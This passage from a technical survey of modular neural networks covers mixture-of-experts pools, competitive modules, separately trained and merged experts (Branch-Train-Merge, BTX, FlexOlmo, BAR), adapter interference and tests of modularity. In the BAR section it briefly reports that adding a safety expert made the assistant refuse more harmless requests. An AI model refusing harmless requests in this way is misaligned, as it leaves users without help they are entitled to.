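The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. Token 2 would have gone to expert 4, but it now goes to expert 2 instead. The router rescales the token's remaining probabilities from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.25 and 0.75.

The full design has 127 routed experts per layer and one shared expert. Each token uses eight experts. A pool of all 127 would make the model an ordinary mixture, while the smallest possible pool would send every token in a document to the same experts. The developers first fixed the pool at 32, but the model then worked best with exactly 32 experts. So they drew a random pool size for each document instead. The table shows MMLU accuracy after a short training run, when an operator keeps only some of the experts:

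| Pool size in training | 8 kept | 16 kept | 32 kept | 64 kept | All 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 | 29.6% | 34.4% | 36.6% | 35.6% | 33.6% |
| Random | 33.7% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 37.7% | 38.1% |

Load balancing also had to change. The usual balancing loss is computed over the few documents that one device processes at a time, so it pushes a document's tokens towards many experts while the pool restricts them to a few. This conflict made training unstable. EMO instead counts expert use across all devices, so different documents can use different pools while the total load stays even.

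The developers trained EMO, a model with 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, on 1 trillion tokens. For comparison, they trained a standard mixture of experts of the same design on the same data. To extract a part for one subject, they ran a few example questions through the model and kept the experts with the highest average probabilities. A single prompt with worked examples was enough to choose them. With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 point on average across the subjects of MMLU and a harder version of it, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost 3 points and the standard model lost 15. A more elaborate method of choosing experts did not prevent the standard model's large losses, which suggests that the separation has to come from training.

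As a complete model, EMO is slightly behind on most tests:

| Test | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

The developers describe this as matching the standard model. That is fair for MMLU, but the GSM8K score is about a seventh lower. Without repeated training runs, it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

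The routing changed as intended. When the developers clustered tokens by the experts they used, the standard model's clusters corresponded to prepositions, proper names or forms of "to be", consistent with the narrow operations that Herbst and colleagues describe. EMO's clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting and US politics. The developers also compared expert use across WebOrganizer's 24 topics. For most pairs, the similarity in expert use was above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO, although EMO's early layers showed little separation between topics.

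Parts of EMO are limited by how general their experts are. On MMLU's catch-all category "other", small parts of EMO did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, and the developers left this category out of their averages. Adding the pools to an ordinary mixture only in a final phase of training had a weaker effect. Keeping 32 experts of that model lowered its MMLU score by 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for the model trained with pools throughout.

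### Competition between groups of neurons

Rossigneux's method, Sparse Competitive Modules, makes parts of an ordinary layer specialise without a learned router. It divides the layer's neurons into groups, measures how strongly each group responds to an image, and turns these strengths into probabilities with a softmax. It keeps the outputs of the strongest group and sets the others to zero.

Two extra terms in the loss shape the competition. Both use entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when one module has all the probability and ln 4 ≈ 1.39 when four modules have equal shares. Training lowers the entropy for each image, which makes each choice clear, and raises the entropy of the average over all images, which keeps every module in use. The routing loss is the first entropy minus the second:

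| Behaviour of four modules | Entropy per image | Entropy of average use | Routing loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image has a clear choice | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Every image clearly chooses module 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear choices, spread evenly over the modules | 0 | 1.39 | −1.39 |

Only the last case lowers the loss, so the method discourages both indecision and module collapse. The routing loss never uses the class labels.

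Rossigneux tested this on a small image network with layers of 512 neurons, mostly with a single layer divided into four modules. On 100 ImageNet classes, the modular network's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network. The mutual information between an image's class and its module, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other, rose from 0.036 to 0.649 out of a possible 1.39. Classes from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance.

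The removal test gave a more mixed result. In the second of the network's three hidden layers, switching off a module reduced performance by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. The ordinary network, divided into blocks in the same way, had a gap of 10.6. In the third layer, the gap was 18.2 for the modular network and 6.8 for the ordinary one. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary network runs all its blocks at once. Even so, an 18-fold rise in mutual information in the second layer came with almost no change in the gap.

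Another experiment used the same routing loss but left all modules active during training. The modules still became associated with particular classes, but each worked poorly on its own because it had learned to rely on the others. Anyone who plans to run modules separately should therefore train them that way.

As the number of modules grew, accuracy held up better with competition than with a learned router. At 16 modules, Rossigneux's method reached 56.8% accuracy and the learned router 51.0%. Similar results on two other small image networks are encouraging, but the method has not yet been tried on language models, and no experiment divided more than three layers.

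### Assigning branches by category

If every example has a category, the designer can decide which module specialises in what. *SpecDrop* (Wang and Lei, 2026) gives a network parallel branches and assigns each category to one of them before training. For the image dataset CIFAR-100, it uses 20 branches, one for each of the dataset's 20 groups of classes. An image's assigned branch gets a weight of 0.7 and every other branch gets 0.3. Dividing by the total of 6.4 gives final weights of 0.109 and 0.047. The assigned branch therefore counts 2.3 times as much as any other, and under simplifying assumptions the image also changes that branch's parameters 2.3 times as much.

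The table compares this with the same branches weighted equally and with an ordinary network of about the same size. In the last row, the branches are adapters on a frozen language model, and the ordinary version is a single adapter.

| Task | Size | Equal weights | SpecDrop | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 1.7 million | 63.1% | 79.2% | 74.5% |
| ImageNet (accuracy) | 22 million | 73.4% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
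| Predicting text (perplexity, lower is better) | 30 million | 45.28 | 45.38 | 44.80 |
| Following instructions (ROUGE-L, higher is better) | 1.2 billion, plus about 225 million in adapters | 0.509 | 0.511 | 0.475 |

SpecDrop also needs the category when it is in use, which reveals part of the answer, so its gains on images are less impressive than they look. In CIFAR-100, knowing the group narrows 100 possible classes to five. When Wang and Lei gave the ordinary networks the same information by ruling out every class outside the group, those networks reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 83.7% on ImageNet, higher than SpecDrop on both. SpecDrop's advantage over an ordinary network disappears if the system has to predict the category itself. With category predictions that were 83.8% accurate, it reached only 69.3% on CIFAR-100.

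SpecDrop produces specialised branches. For 68% of the CIFAR-100 groups and all 46 ImageNet groups, switching off the assigned branch hurt performance more than switching off any other branch. The same was true for 94% of the categories in the text-prediction task, but the language model didn't improve, so specialisation alone evidently doesn't make a model's answers better.

Wang and Lei attribute the difference to how much the categories overlap. Each image belongs to one group, while 56% of the text passages they examined touched on two or more topics. Another explanation is that knowing an image's group rules out most wrong answers, while knowing a document's source helps little in predicting its next word. Their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the categories that didn't overlap were also the ones derived from the answers.

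When each CIFAR-100 image used only its assigned branch, accuracy fell to 57.7%, lower than with equal weights, even though every branch was perfectly matched to its group. Adding a shared branch that processed every image raised accuracy to 77.0%. Specialised modules still seem to need a way to learn what all the categories have in common.

### Labelled or emergent domains

Labels are the better choice when people must know in advance which module holds what. In FlexOlmo, for example, each expert is labelled by the data owner it belongs to. Labels also help when the correct division is known, as in Mittal and colleagues' experiments, where assigned modules usually did better than learned routing. But when the system is in use, it must be able to get the label or predict it accurately.

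EMO's developers argue against predefined domains for general language models because labels for a whole training corpus are hard to obtain and often ambiguous, and a fixed list may omit a domain that a later user needs. This is plausible, but their experiments compare EMO with standard mixtures and models without experts, so the results don't show how EMO would perform against a model of equal size with labelled experts. Document boundaries are also an imperfect signal, since a long discussion that moves from medicine to tax law gets one pool of experts for both.

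With emergent domains, nobody can know before training which experts will handle medicine. Removing those experts later would not remove everything the model learned from medical data, because every document also changes the attention layers and the shared expert. Neither limitation matters much to an operator who only wants a smaller medical model. The operator can find the right experts after training by using a few medical questions, which takes far less work than labelling a trillion tokens beforehand.

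## Training modules separately, joining them and replacing them

If a designer settles in advance which module will handle which domain, different teams can train the modules at different times and on different data. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix a shared base, usually a pretrained model.
2. Train each module against that base on its own data.
3. Join the modules in one network.
4. Adjust the router.
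5. Test the old abilities again, along with the new ones.

The second step requires modules that can be trained autonomously, and the third requires modules that can be reused, because each one has to work in a network other than the one it was trained in. To replace a module later, engineers train a new version and repeat the last three steps. A strict test of replaceability would skip the fourth step, because adjusting the router changes more than the module.

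### Averaging the weights

The simplest way to join two networks of the same design is to average their parameters. This can fail even if both networks are perfect. Suppose a house's price is three times its size minus its age. In one network, neuron A passes on the size, neuron B passes on the age, and the output weights are 3 and −1. The other network has the same two neurons in the opposite order. After averaging, each neuron computes half the size plus half the age, and both output weights are 1, so the network returns size plus age, and its predicted price wrongly rises with age. For a size of 5 and an age of 2, both original networks output 13, but the averaged network outputs 7.

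Copies of one partly trained network are more likely to keep their neurons in the same roles. In *Branch-Train-Merge*, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They trained a "seed" language model, copied it eight times, and trained each copy on one domain, such as US court opinions. They also tried leaving out the seed phase and starting all eight models from identical random values. Averaging those models gave a perplexity in the thousands, so a shared random start is evidently not enough for averaging to work.

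Averaging worked much better when half of the training was spent on the seed. The table shows perplexity (lower is better) on the eight training domains for models with 1.3 billion parameters each.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all eight domains | 14.2 |
| Equal average of the eight experts' parameters | 18.0 |
| The single expert that best fits the domain | 13.8 |
| Average weighted by how well each expert fits the domain | 13.4 |
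| Experts run separately, with their predictions combined | 13.0 |

The equal average was still worse than the single model. The weighted average did better, but engineers have to compute a new one for each domain, and most of its advantage comes from the best-fitting expert.

Branch-Train-Merge therefore normally keeps the experts separate and combines their predictions, as c-BTM later did with clusters. Over the eight training domains and eight new ones, the combined predictions had a perplexity of 14.6, compared with 16.3 for the single model. Eight models trained on random splits did worse, at 18.9, so the gain did not come just from having more models. But the eight experts have 10.4 billion parameters in total, and running them all takes about eight times as much computation as running one.

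### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small "stitch" layer. Engineers train only the stitch layer and freeze the rest. Researchers first used the method to compare what different networks had learned. They found that small image networks trained on the same dataset could usually be stitched with little loss of accuracy, even if their random starting values differed.

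Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, joined parts of large image models that had been trained on different data for different purposes. They connected the early layers of DINOv2, trained on images alone, to the late layers of SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Both models have 24 layers. On a test of classifying satellite images, with a simple classifier on top, DINOv2 alone scored 46.7% and SigLIP2 alone 53.5%.

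| Training of the stitch layer | Join after layer 2 | After layer 10 | After layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification task only | 25.1% | 52.6% | 68.6% |
| First match SigLIP2's features at the join, then the task | 33.1% | 59.3% | 70.3% |
| First match SigLIP2's final features, then the task | 51.7% | 61.1% | 71.8% |

Early joins are difficult for two reasons. The task's gradient has to pass through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch, much as it had to pass through several modules in Glasmachers' chains. Matching the features at the join avoids that problem, but the frozen layers can then magnify any small mismatch that remains. If each layer enlarged the mismatch by a fifth, 22 layers would make it about 55 times as large, while two layers would make it only 1.4 times as large. Training the stitch to reproduce the final features penalises the mismatches that affect those features.

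The stitched models often beat both originals, but they also had an extra trainable layer. To check whether this explained the gain, Mai and colleagues inserted the same layer into each original model. The stitched versions still did better, so the two originals seem to have complementary strengths.

A stitch translates between one pair of networks at one depth, so it doesn't create an interface that a third network can use. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025), which stitches models trained on separate datasets, warns that a poorly trained stitch can disrupt any network that uses it.

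Stitching can still reduce the resources needed to use several models together. Some systems that answer questions about images run two image models side by side. Mai and colleagues had the two models share their early layers but kept their later layers separate. With 14 shared layers and nine separate ones, adding the second model increased resource use by 40% instead of 100%, and the system kept 84% of the benefit of having both.

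### From separate models to one mixture of experts

Branch-Train-Merge produces a collection of models that is awkward to train further as a unit. In *Branch-Train-MiX*, Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024) turned such a collection into one mixture-of-experts model. Their method, BTX, starts with three copies of the language model Llama-2 7B and trains one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. It then uses the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model as experts. It averages all the other parameters, including the attention layers, adds a new router, and trains the whole model on data from every domain.

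This last stage used 80 billion tokens and about 23% of the computation. It was worthwhile, partly because the separate models had forgotten a lot. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the original model scored 58.5, the mathematics model 37.1 and the code model 29.9. The joined model averaged 47.9 over several kinds of test, compared with 43.4 for combining the separate models' predictions and 44.5 for an ordinary model trained on the same data.

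Another comparison suggests that separate training contributed less to the scores than these figures imply. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also made a mixture from four identical copies of Llama-2 and trained it jointly from the start. It reached 47.3 with slightly more computation than BTX. The main advantage of separate training was speed, since BTX processed about twice as many tokens for the same computation.

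In shorter runs, freezing the experts during the joint stage and training only the rest gave an average of 34.7, compared with 34.6 when the experts were trained too. The experts had apparently already learned what they needed, and the joint stage mainly fitted the router and the averaged layers to them.

The score fell much further, to 22.2, when the researchers divided each of the four feed-forward networks into quarters and built every new expert from one quarter of each. The router runs two experts per token, so it could now use only half of any domain's network for each token.

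BTX's experts are thus less independent in the second stage than in the first. The method also requires someone to have access to all the data at once, so organisations that can't share their data can't use it.

### FlexOlmo: experts trained beside a frozen one

FlexOlmo is designed to avoid the joint stage. Experts trained freely from the same base drifted too far apart to be joined afterwards, so in FlexOlmo every new expert learns to work with the same frozen parts. Each data owner receives the public model and builds a mixture of two experts from it, both starting as copies of the public feed-forward networks. The owner freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on private data.

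The router has a separate row of numbers for each expert, so each owner can train the row for its own expert. The row starts as the average embedding of a sample of the owner's documents, and training then adjusts it along with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen. To join the experts, the developers stack the rows.

Stacking has a weakness because each row was trained only against the public one. Suppose a sentence about history gives the public expert a score of 1.0, the mathematics expert 1.2 and the code expert 1.1. Both specialists outscore the public expert, even though history is outside their specialties. FlexOlmo adds a negative bias to each specialist's score, so the original score must exceed the public expert's by a margin for the specialist to rank higher. With a bias of −0.3, the specialists' scores fall to 0.9 and 0.8, below the public expert's 1.0.

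The developers removed these features one after another from a version with four experts. The table gives averages for 24 tasks.

| Version | Average | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 | 8.1 |
| Experts trained without the frozen partner | 38.8 | 19.3 |
| Frozen partner, but no bias and no document embeddings | 44.4 | 44.9 |
| Frozen partner and document embeddings, but no bias | 45.8 | 50.0 |
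| All three features | 46.7 | 51.5 |
| All three, plus optional tuning of the router | 47.8 | 50.7 |

The frozen partner matters most. Without it, the joined model lost most of its ability in mathematics, even though the mathematics expert scored 50.4 on its own. For comparison, a mixture trained on all the data without restrictions scored 46.3 with the same computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

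The full model has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit. The developers assembled these datasets to imitate private ones. On 31 tasks, *FlexOlmo* reports an average relative gain of 41% over the public model. Its overall averages, 42.4 for the public model and 52.4 for the full one, give a relative gain of only 24%. Mathematics and code account for about half of this second gain, because the public model could do very little of either. The best earlier method tested, a version of Branch-Train-Merge, averaged 47.6.

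The comparison with the public model also does not account for the computation needed to run each model. FlexOlmo uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters on each token, while the public model has 7 billion. In a separate test with equal training computation, a three-expert version scored 52.8 against 49.8 for the ordinary model Olmo 2, but took 2.5 times as much computation to run.

### What removing an expert guarantees

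To withdraw an owner's data, an operator deletes the owner's expert and its row in the router. No other parameters were trained on that data, so the deletion removes its direct influence on the model without retraining. When the developers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on other tasks. *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025), by Ai2, the research institute that led the project, says owners can deactivate their data at any time.

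The guarantee holds only if, among other conditions, the base was not trained on the same data, as Li and colleagues had already noted about Branch-Train-Merge. Their experiments also show that a drop in performance does not prove that data has been removed. When they deleted the expert for a domain, average perplexity on that domain rose from 17.2 to 26.6, even though the seed model had been trained on the domain and retained its influence.

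Other owners' datasets must not contain copies of the data either. Near-duplicates cause the same problem for random shards. In FlexOlmo's experiments, a classifier separated news from the public web text, so any article it missed would have stayed in the public model's training data.

The optional router tuning weakens the guarantee further. It adjusts all the rows together, using public documents that resemble the private ones. A classifier trained on the private data picks these documents, so the remaining rows may keep a faint trace of data that an owner later withdraws. An operator who wants the strict guarantee should leave the router untuned or retune it after each removal. Removing an expert also doesn't affect copies of the model that other people have already downloaded.

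Before removal, an expert may also reproduce some of its training text. The developers gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and had it generate ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. They extracted 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 1.6% from an ordinary model trained on the same data. The rate was 0.1% for a model that had not seen the data, which is a more useful baseline than the 60% Ai2 cites for a deliberately overfitted model. For sensitive data, the developers recommend differentially private training, which limits how much any one document can affect the parameters.

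### BAR: adding skills to a finished assistant

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text. Turning a language model into an assistant takes further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for correct answers that software can check, such as the result of a calculation. Before these stages, developers often add mid-training, in which the model trains on tens of billions of tokens from a specialised field.

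*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended separate training to all these stages. Its method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished assistant with 7 billion parameters and adds experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety. As in FlexOlmo, each expert trains next to a frozen copy of the original. The mathematics and code experts go through all three stages, while the other two need only supervised fine-tuning.

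Freezing everything else, as FlexOlmo does, failed here. Tool use involves new special tokens, and when the layers that read and write tokens were frozen, the tool-use expert scored 20.3, hardly better than the 19.6 of a model without that training. With those layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4. Reinforcement learning in mathematics made no progress until the attention layers were unfrozen too. BAR therefore unfreezes more of the shared layers at each stage. Each expert ends up with its own version of these layers, and BAR averages the versions when it joins the experts. It then trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

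The table compares the result with other ways of adding the same four skills. The overall score also includes knowledge, reasoning and chat.

| Method | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
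| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |
| BTX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Averaging the weights after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |

Averaging the models after mid-training produced a model that barely worked. Averaging them without mid-training scored 36.9 overall, which suggests that the longer training had moved the models too far apart, even though they all came from one base. BTX also trains its experts without a frozen partner, and Morrison and colleagues think this made the experts stronger individually but harder to combine. Their results may understate how well the original BTX works, because they describe training only the router after joining the experts, without the long joint training stage.

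Full retraining remains the best method overall, mostly because it leads by almost 10 points in code. It requires the original pretraining checkpoint and all the mid-training data, which most people who adapt a model don't have.

The comparison with retraining is also uneven in BAR's favour. The retrained model has one feed-forward network per layer, while BAR has five. Judging by the parameter counts of FlexOlmo, which has the same design, each extra expert adds about 4.25 billion parameters, so BAR has roughly 24 billion. It also needs nearly all its experts for every token. Its overall score was 48.2 with four of the five experts active, but fell to 36.8 with three. A retrained model of similar size would be a fairer comparison, but Morrison and colleagues did not train one.

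### Adding experts and checking the old abilities

Morrison and colleagues also added the experts one at a time and tested the model after each one. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains harder ones from competitions.

| Experts | Overall | Code | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 31.3 | 11.8 | 40.2 | 7.0 |
| + mathematics | 38.9 | 20.2 | 75.8 | 40.0 |
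| + code | 42.3 | 48.1 | 79.8 | 37.3 |
| + tool use | 46.5 | 48.3 | 80.6 | 32.4 |
| + safety | 49.1 | 49.9 | 80.8 | 31.6 |

They conclude that the experts do not interfere with one another. The mathematics average supports this, since it fell only from 57.9 to 56.2, but it combines a loss of about a fifth on MATH with an offsetting gain on GSM8K. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because a second set of scores for the finished model, given in the detailed results, puts MATH at 33.4, still well below 40.0.

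The original assistant's chat score also fell, from 48.9 to 38.7 by the time all four experts were in place. Retraining reduced it too, but only to about 43. The safety expert raised most safety scores but made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests, and the score for handling these correctly fell from 98.8 to 88.0. An engineer who adds an expert should therefore repeat every test that matters and check each result separately, because category averages can hide a serious loss.

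### Exchanging one expert for another

Morrison and colleagues ran the most direct test of replaceability. They trained two code experts, the first on older data and the second on newer data and with reinforcement learning. Alone, the experts scored 29.7 and 50.4 on code. Replacing the first with the second in the joined model raised its code score from 33.4 to 49.9, a gain of 16.5 points, or about 80% of the new expert's 20.7-point advantage. The other experts' feed-forward networks stayed unchanged. Chat rose by 1.9 points, and no other category moved by more than 0.5.

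This is good evidence that experts within one family can be replaced. Both versions came from the same base and the same team, so the test doesn't show that BAR could accept an expert built on a different base. The exchange also required retraining the router, and it changed the average of the shared layers because reinforcement learning had altered the second expert's copy of them.

The experts were not trained entirely independently either, because Morrison and colleagues mixed the original assistant's general fine-tuning data into every expert's training. When they fine-tuned the mathematics expert on mathematics alone, its chat score was 15.7 instead of 40.9, and its overall score was 25.8 instead of 36.8. Every team therefore needs the general data, or something like it, as well as the shared base.

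### What separate training saves

Suppose that training on one domain costs one unit and that a developer adds four domains over time. If every addition means retraining on all the domains so far, the total cost is

1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 units

Training four separate experts takes 4 units plus four rounds of router training, or 4.4 units in total if each round takes 0.1. For *n* domains, repeated retraining takes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 units, while separate experts take *n* before router training. With ten domains, the totals are 55 and 10. Upgrading one of four existing domains takes 4 units with retraining, or 1 unit plus router training with separate experts.

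The saving comes only from adding or changing domains at different times. A developer who has all four datasets at the start can train on them together once, using the same 4 units. Each BAR expert also takes somewhat more than one unit to train, because it trains as part of a two-expert model.

Moving to a new base removes most of the advantage because, as Morrison and colleagues acknowledge, every expert currently has to be retrained. If the developer moved to a better base with each new domain, the separate experts would take 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 units of training too. The larger model also takes more compute to run for every user, which may outweigh the savings in training if many people use it. Separate experts are therefore most attractive when the base is stable, the domains change often and the model has few users, or when the data can't be brought together.

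### Reusing adapters, and when they interfere

Engineers use the same procedure on a smaller scale with adapters. They train a LoRA adapter against a frozen model, and anyone with the same model can load it. Using one adapter at a time is simple because the model's weights are exactly those it was trained with, but problems start when engineers add several adapters to the same weights.

Two adapters interfere at a layer if they respond to overlapping directions in the input and change the same outputs. Suppose adapter A adds 4 times the first input number to one of the layer's outputs. For an input of (1, 0) from A's task, it adds 4. Adapter B, trained for another task, adds −3 × (0.8 × first number + 0.6 × second number) to the same output. With both loaded, the output changes by 4 − 2.4 = 1.6, so B cancels more than half of A's effect. If B responded only to the second number, it would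 add nothing for this input, and A would keep its full effect.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Model Merging with Multi-Layer Aggregated Routing Evidence*, studied how to merge image models fine-tuned for 8, 14 or 20 tasks. They subtract the pretrained weights from each fine-tuned model and keep only the strongest directions of the difference, which gives each task a low-rank update like a LoRA adapter. Permanently adding all the updates to the pretrained weights applies the same combination to every image and can weaken the directions a particular task needs.

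Their method chooses which updates to merge for each image. It first runs the image through a model with all the updates merged and measures how much of the image's internal representation lies outside each task's directions. If the representation is (3, 4), a task whose only direction is the first axis leaves 4 outside, and one whose only direction is the second axis leaves 3, so the second task fits better. The method averages this measure over several layers, merges only the updates of the best-fitting tasks, and runs the image through the resulting model, so each image needs two passes. It did better than the other merging methods in all nine combinations of model and number of tasks. Its largest gain over the best of them was 2.19 points on the smallest model and 0.69 on the largest.

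After choosing the right updates, the system must still choose which task's classifier to use. For satellite images from the EuroSAT dataset that also resembled other tasks, the routing evidence ranked the right task first 90.10% of the time, but the right task's classifier had the highest raw score only 60.35% of the time. Separately trained classifiers have no common scale for their scores, an interface problem that also arises when engineers combine separate yes-or-no classifiers for digits. Multiplying each classifier's scores by the routing evidence raised the 60.35% figure to 89.37%.

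Adapters that don't interfere with each other may still fail to work together, as with the two facts about the painter's teacher. Before relying on a combination of adapters, an engineer should test it on each adapter's original task and on questions that need several adapters at once.

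## Testing whether a trained network is modular

Engineers who join separately trained modules know where each one begins and ends, but in a network trained in one piece they have to search for the modules. They can look for groups of units with strong weights inside each group and weak ones between groups, or for parts of the network that do different work. A test for one is poor evidence about the other. Béna and Goodman's two sub-networks, for example, could have few links between them and still hardly specialise.

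### Newman's Q

*Q*, the statistic that Béna and Goodman used, is the physicist Mark Newman's modularity score. For a graph with *m* edges between its nodes and a division of the nodes into groups,

*Q* = Σ [*L*_c/*m* − (*d*_c/2*m*)²]

where *L*_c is the number of edges inside group *c* and *d*_c is the number of edge ends at its nodes. The two terms are the actual share of edges inside the group and the share expected from random pairing of the edge ends.

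Take two triangles, ABC and DEF, with one more edge between C and D. The graph has seven edges and so 14 edge ends. Each triangle contains three of the edges and seven of the ends, which gives

*Q* = 2(3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36

Moving C into the group with D, E and F lowers *Q* to 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group gives 0.

A high *Q* does not prove that a graph has real groups. In a ring of 12 nodes, each with an edge to its two neighbours, every node is in the same position. Yet cutting the ring into four arcs of three nodes gives *Q* = 4(2/12 − 1/16) ≈ 0.42, which is higher than the score of the two triangles. A search for the best division will find a fairly high score in many graphs, so a score means little unless it is compared with scores from similar graphs that have no groups.

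### Clusters in the weights

Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, made this kind of comparison for neural networks. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They then looked for a division with a low normalised cut, or n-cut, which *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines as

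n-cut = ½ Σ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest)/vol(*X*ᵢ)

Here *W* is the total strength of the connections that leave group *X*ᵢ, and vol adds up the strengths of all the connections at each of the group's neurons. Each triangle in the example has one edge leaving it and a volume of 7, so the n-cut is ½(1/7 + 1/7) ≈ 0.14. Putting C in the wrong group raises it to 0.35.

Finding the lowest n-cut is impractical in a large network, so researchers use spectral clustering, which solves an easier version of the problem. It uses the matrix of connections to give each neuron a few coordinates, so that strongly connected neurons tend to get similar ones. It then groups the neurons by these coordinates with *k*-means.

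Filan and colleagues compared the trained networks with four kinds of control:

| Control network | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Random starting weights | The architecture alone produces the clusters |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each layer | The sizes of the weights produce them, whatever their arrangement |
| The same, but with missing connections left where they are | The pattern of missing connections produces them |
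| A network trained on random data | Training on anything at all produces them |

Trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more clusterable than trained networks whose weights had been shuffled. The evidence was weaker for small convolutional networks and for divisions into only two clusters. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights and destroys only their arrangement, so the less consistent advantage over shuffled networks suggests that part of the effect comes from the sizes.

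A network can also beat every shuffle and still have strong connections between its clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*. They defined clusterability, *C*, as the sum of the squared weights inside clusters divided by the sum of all the squared weights. The first layer of the house-price network scores 3.3600/3.3623, or 0.999, if the size and situation modules are the clusters. When the researchers split a network trained on CIFAR-10 images into two clusters, it scored only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random split.

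All these measures depend partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. If a neuron replaces negative totals with zero, multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change the network's answers, but it may change both the n-cut and *C*.

### Training a network to form clusters

Golechha and colleagues also trained networks to be clusterable. They assigned neurons to equal blocks in advance and minimised the ordinary loss minus λ*C*, where *C* is the clusterability, mostly with λ = 40. A small transformer learned addition with remainders perfectly even though its clusterability rose to 1, which means its weights were completely separated into blocks.

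To see what the clusters did, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues ran a CIFAR-10 network with one of its four clusters switched off, and then with only that cluster switched on. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for recognising trucks. They concluded in the February 2025 version of their paper that the clusters specialise, but in a revised abstract they report that clustered models "do not exhibit more task specialization, but do form smaller circuits". A circuit is what remains of a network after pruning every connection that does not contribute to recognising a given class.

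Both statements can be true. A cluster may well be specialised for deer, but a block of neurons of the same size in an ordinary network may be just as specialised for something. In one layer, Rossigneux's ordinary network had almost the same gap as the modular one. Smaller circuits still help anyone trace how the network reaches an answer.

Another way to encourage clusters is to give every neuron a position in space and penalise long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies this to reinforcement learning networks. It still treats finding functional modules as a further step after training, which is sensible given Golechha and colleagues' revised result.

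### Ablation and double dissociation

Researchers can find out what a part of a network does by removing it (ablation) and measuring what the network can no longer do. The simplest method sets the outputs of the part's neurons to zero, but this can exaggerate the damage because later layers may never receive a zero from those neurons in normal use. If a neuron always outputs about 5, for example, replacing its output with its average disrupts the later layers less than replacing it with zero.

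An ablation that harms one task and spares another is only weak evidence that a network is modular. Suppose a network performs an easy task and a hard one, and both use all of its neurons. Removing any tenth of the neurons might ruin the hard task and leave the easy one intact, even though no part is specialised. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only the first task and removing another part harms only the second. A difference in difficulty can't easily explain both results.

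Saha and colleagues turn this into an index:

DDI = max(0, min(*s*₁, *s*₂) − max(*c*₁, *c*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the intended losses of accuracy, on task 1 when A is missing and on task 2 when B is missing. The collateral losses *c*₁ and *c*₂ are those on the other task each time. Two invented cases show how it works:

| | Task 1 without A | Task 2 without A | Task 1 without B | Task 2 without B | DDI |
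|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate modules | −40 points | −5 | −10 | −30 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| One hard task, one easy | −40 points | 0 | −35 | −5 | 0 |

In the second case, removing A looks like a clean success until the researchers remove B as well.

Ablation can also miss modules when two parts can each do the same job, because removing either one has no effect. Running each part alone, as Golechha and colleagues did, would reveal the duplicates.

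### Masks that find the weights of a sub-task

To choose which part of a trained network to remove, Csordás and colleagues froze its weights and gave each one a probability of staying in use, starting at 0.9. They then trained these probabilities on one sub-task, with a penalty for keeping weights, and kept every weight whose probability ended above 0.5. The resulting mask marks the weights that the sub-task needs, and inverting it removes those weights and keeps the others.

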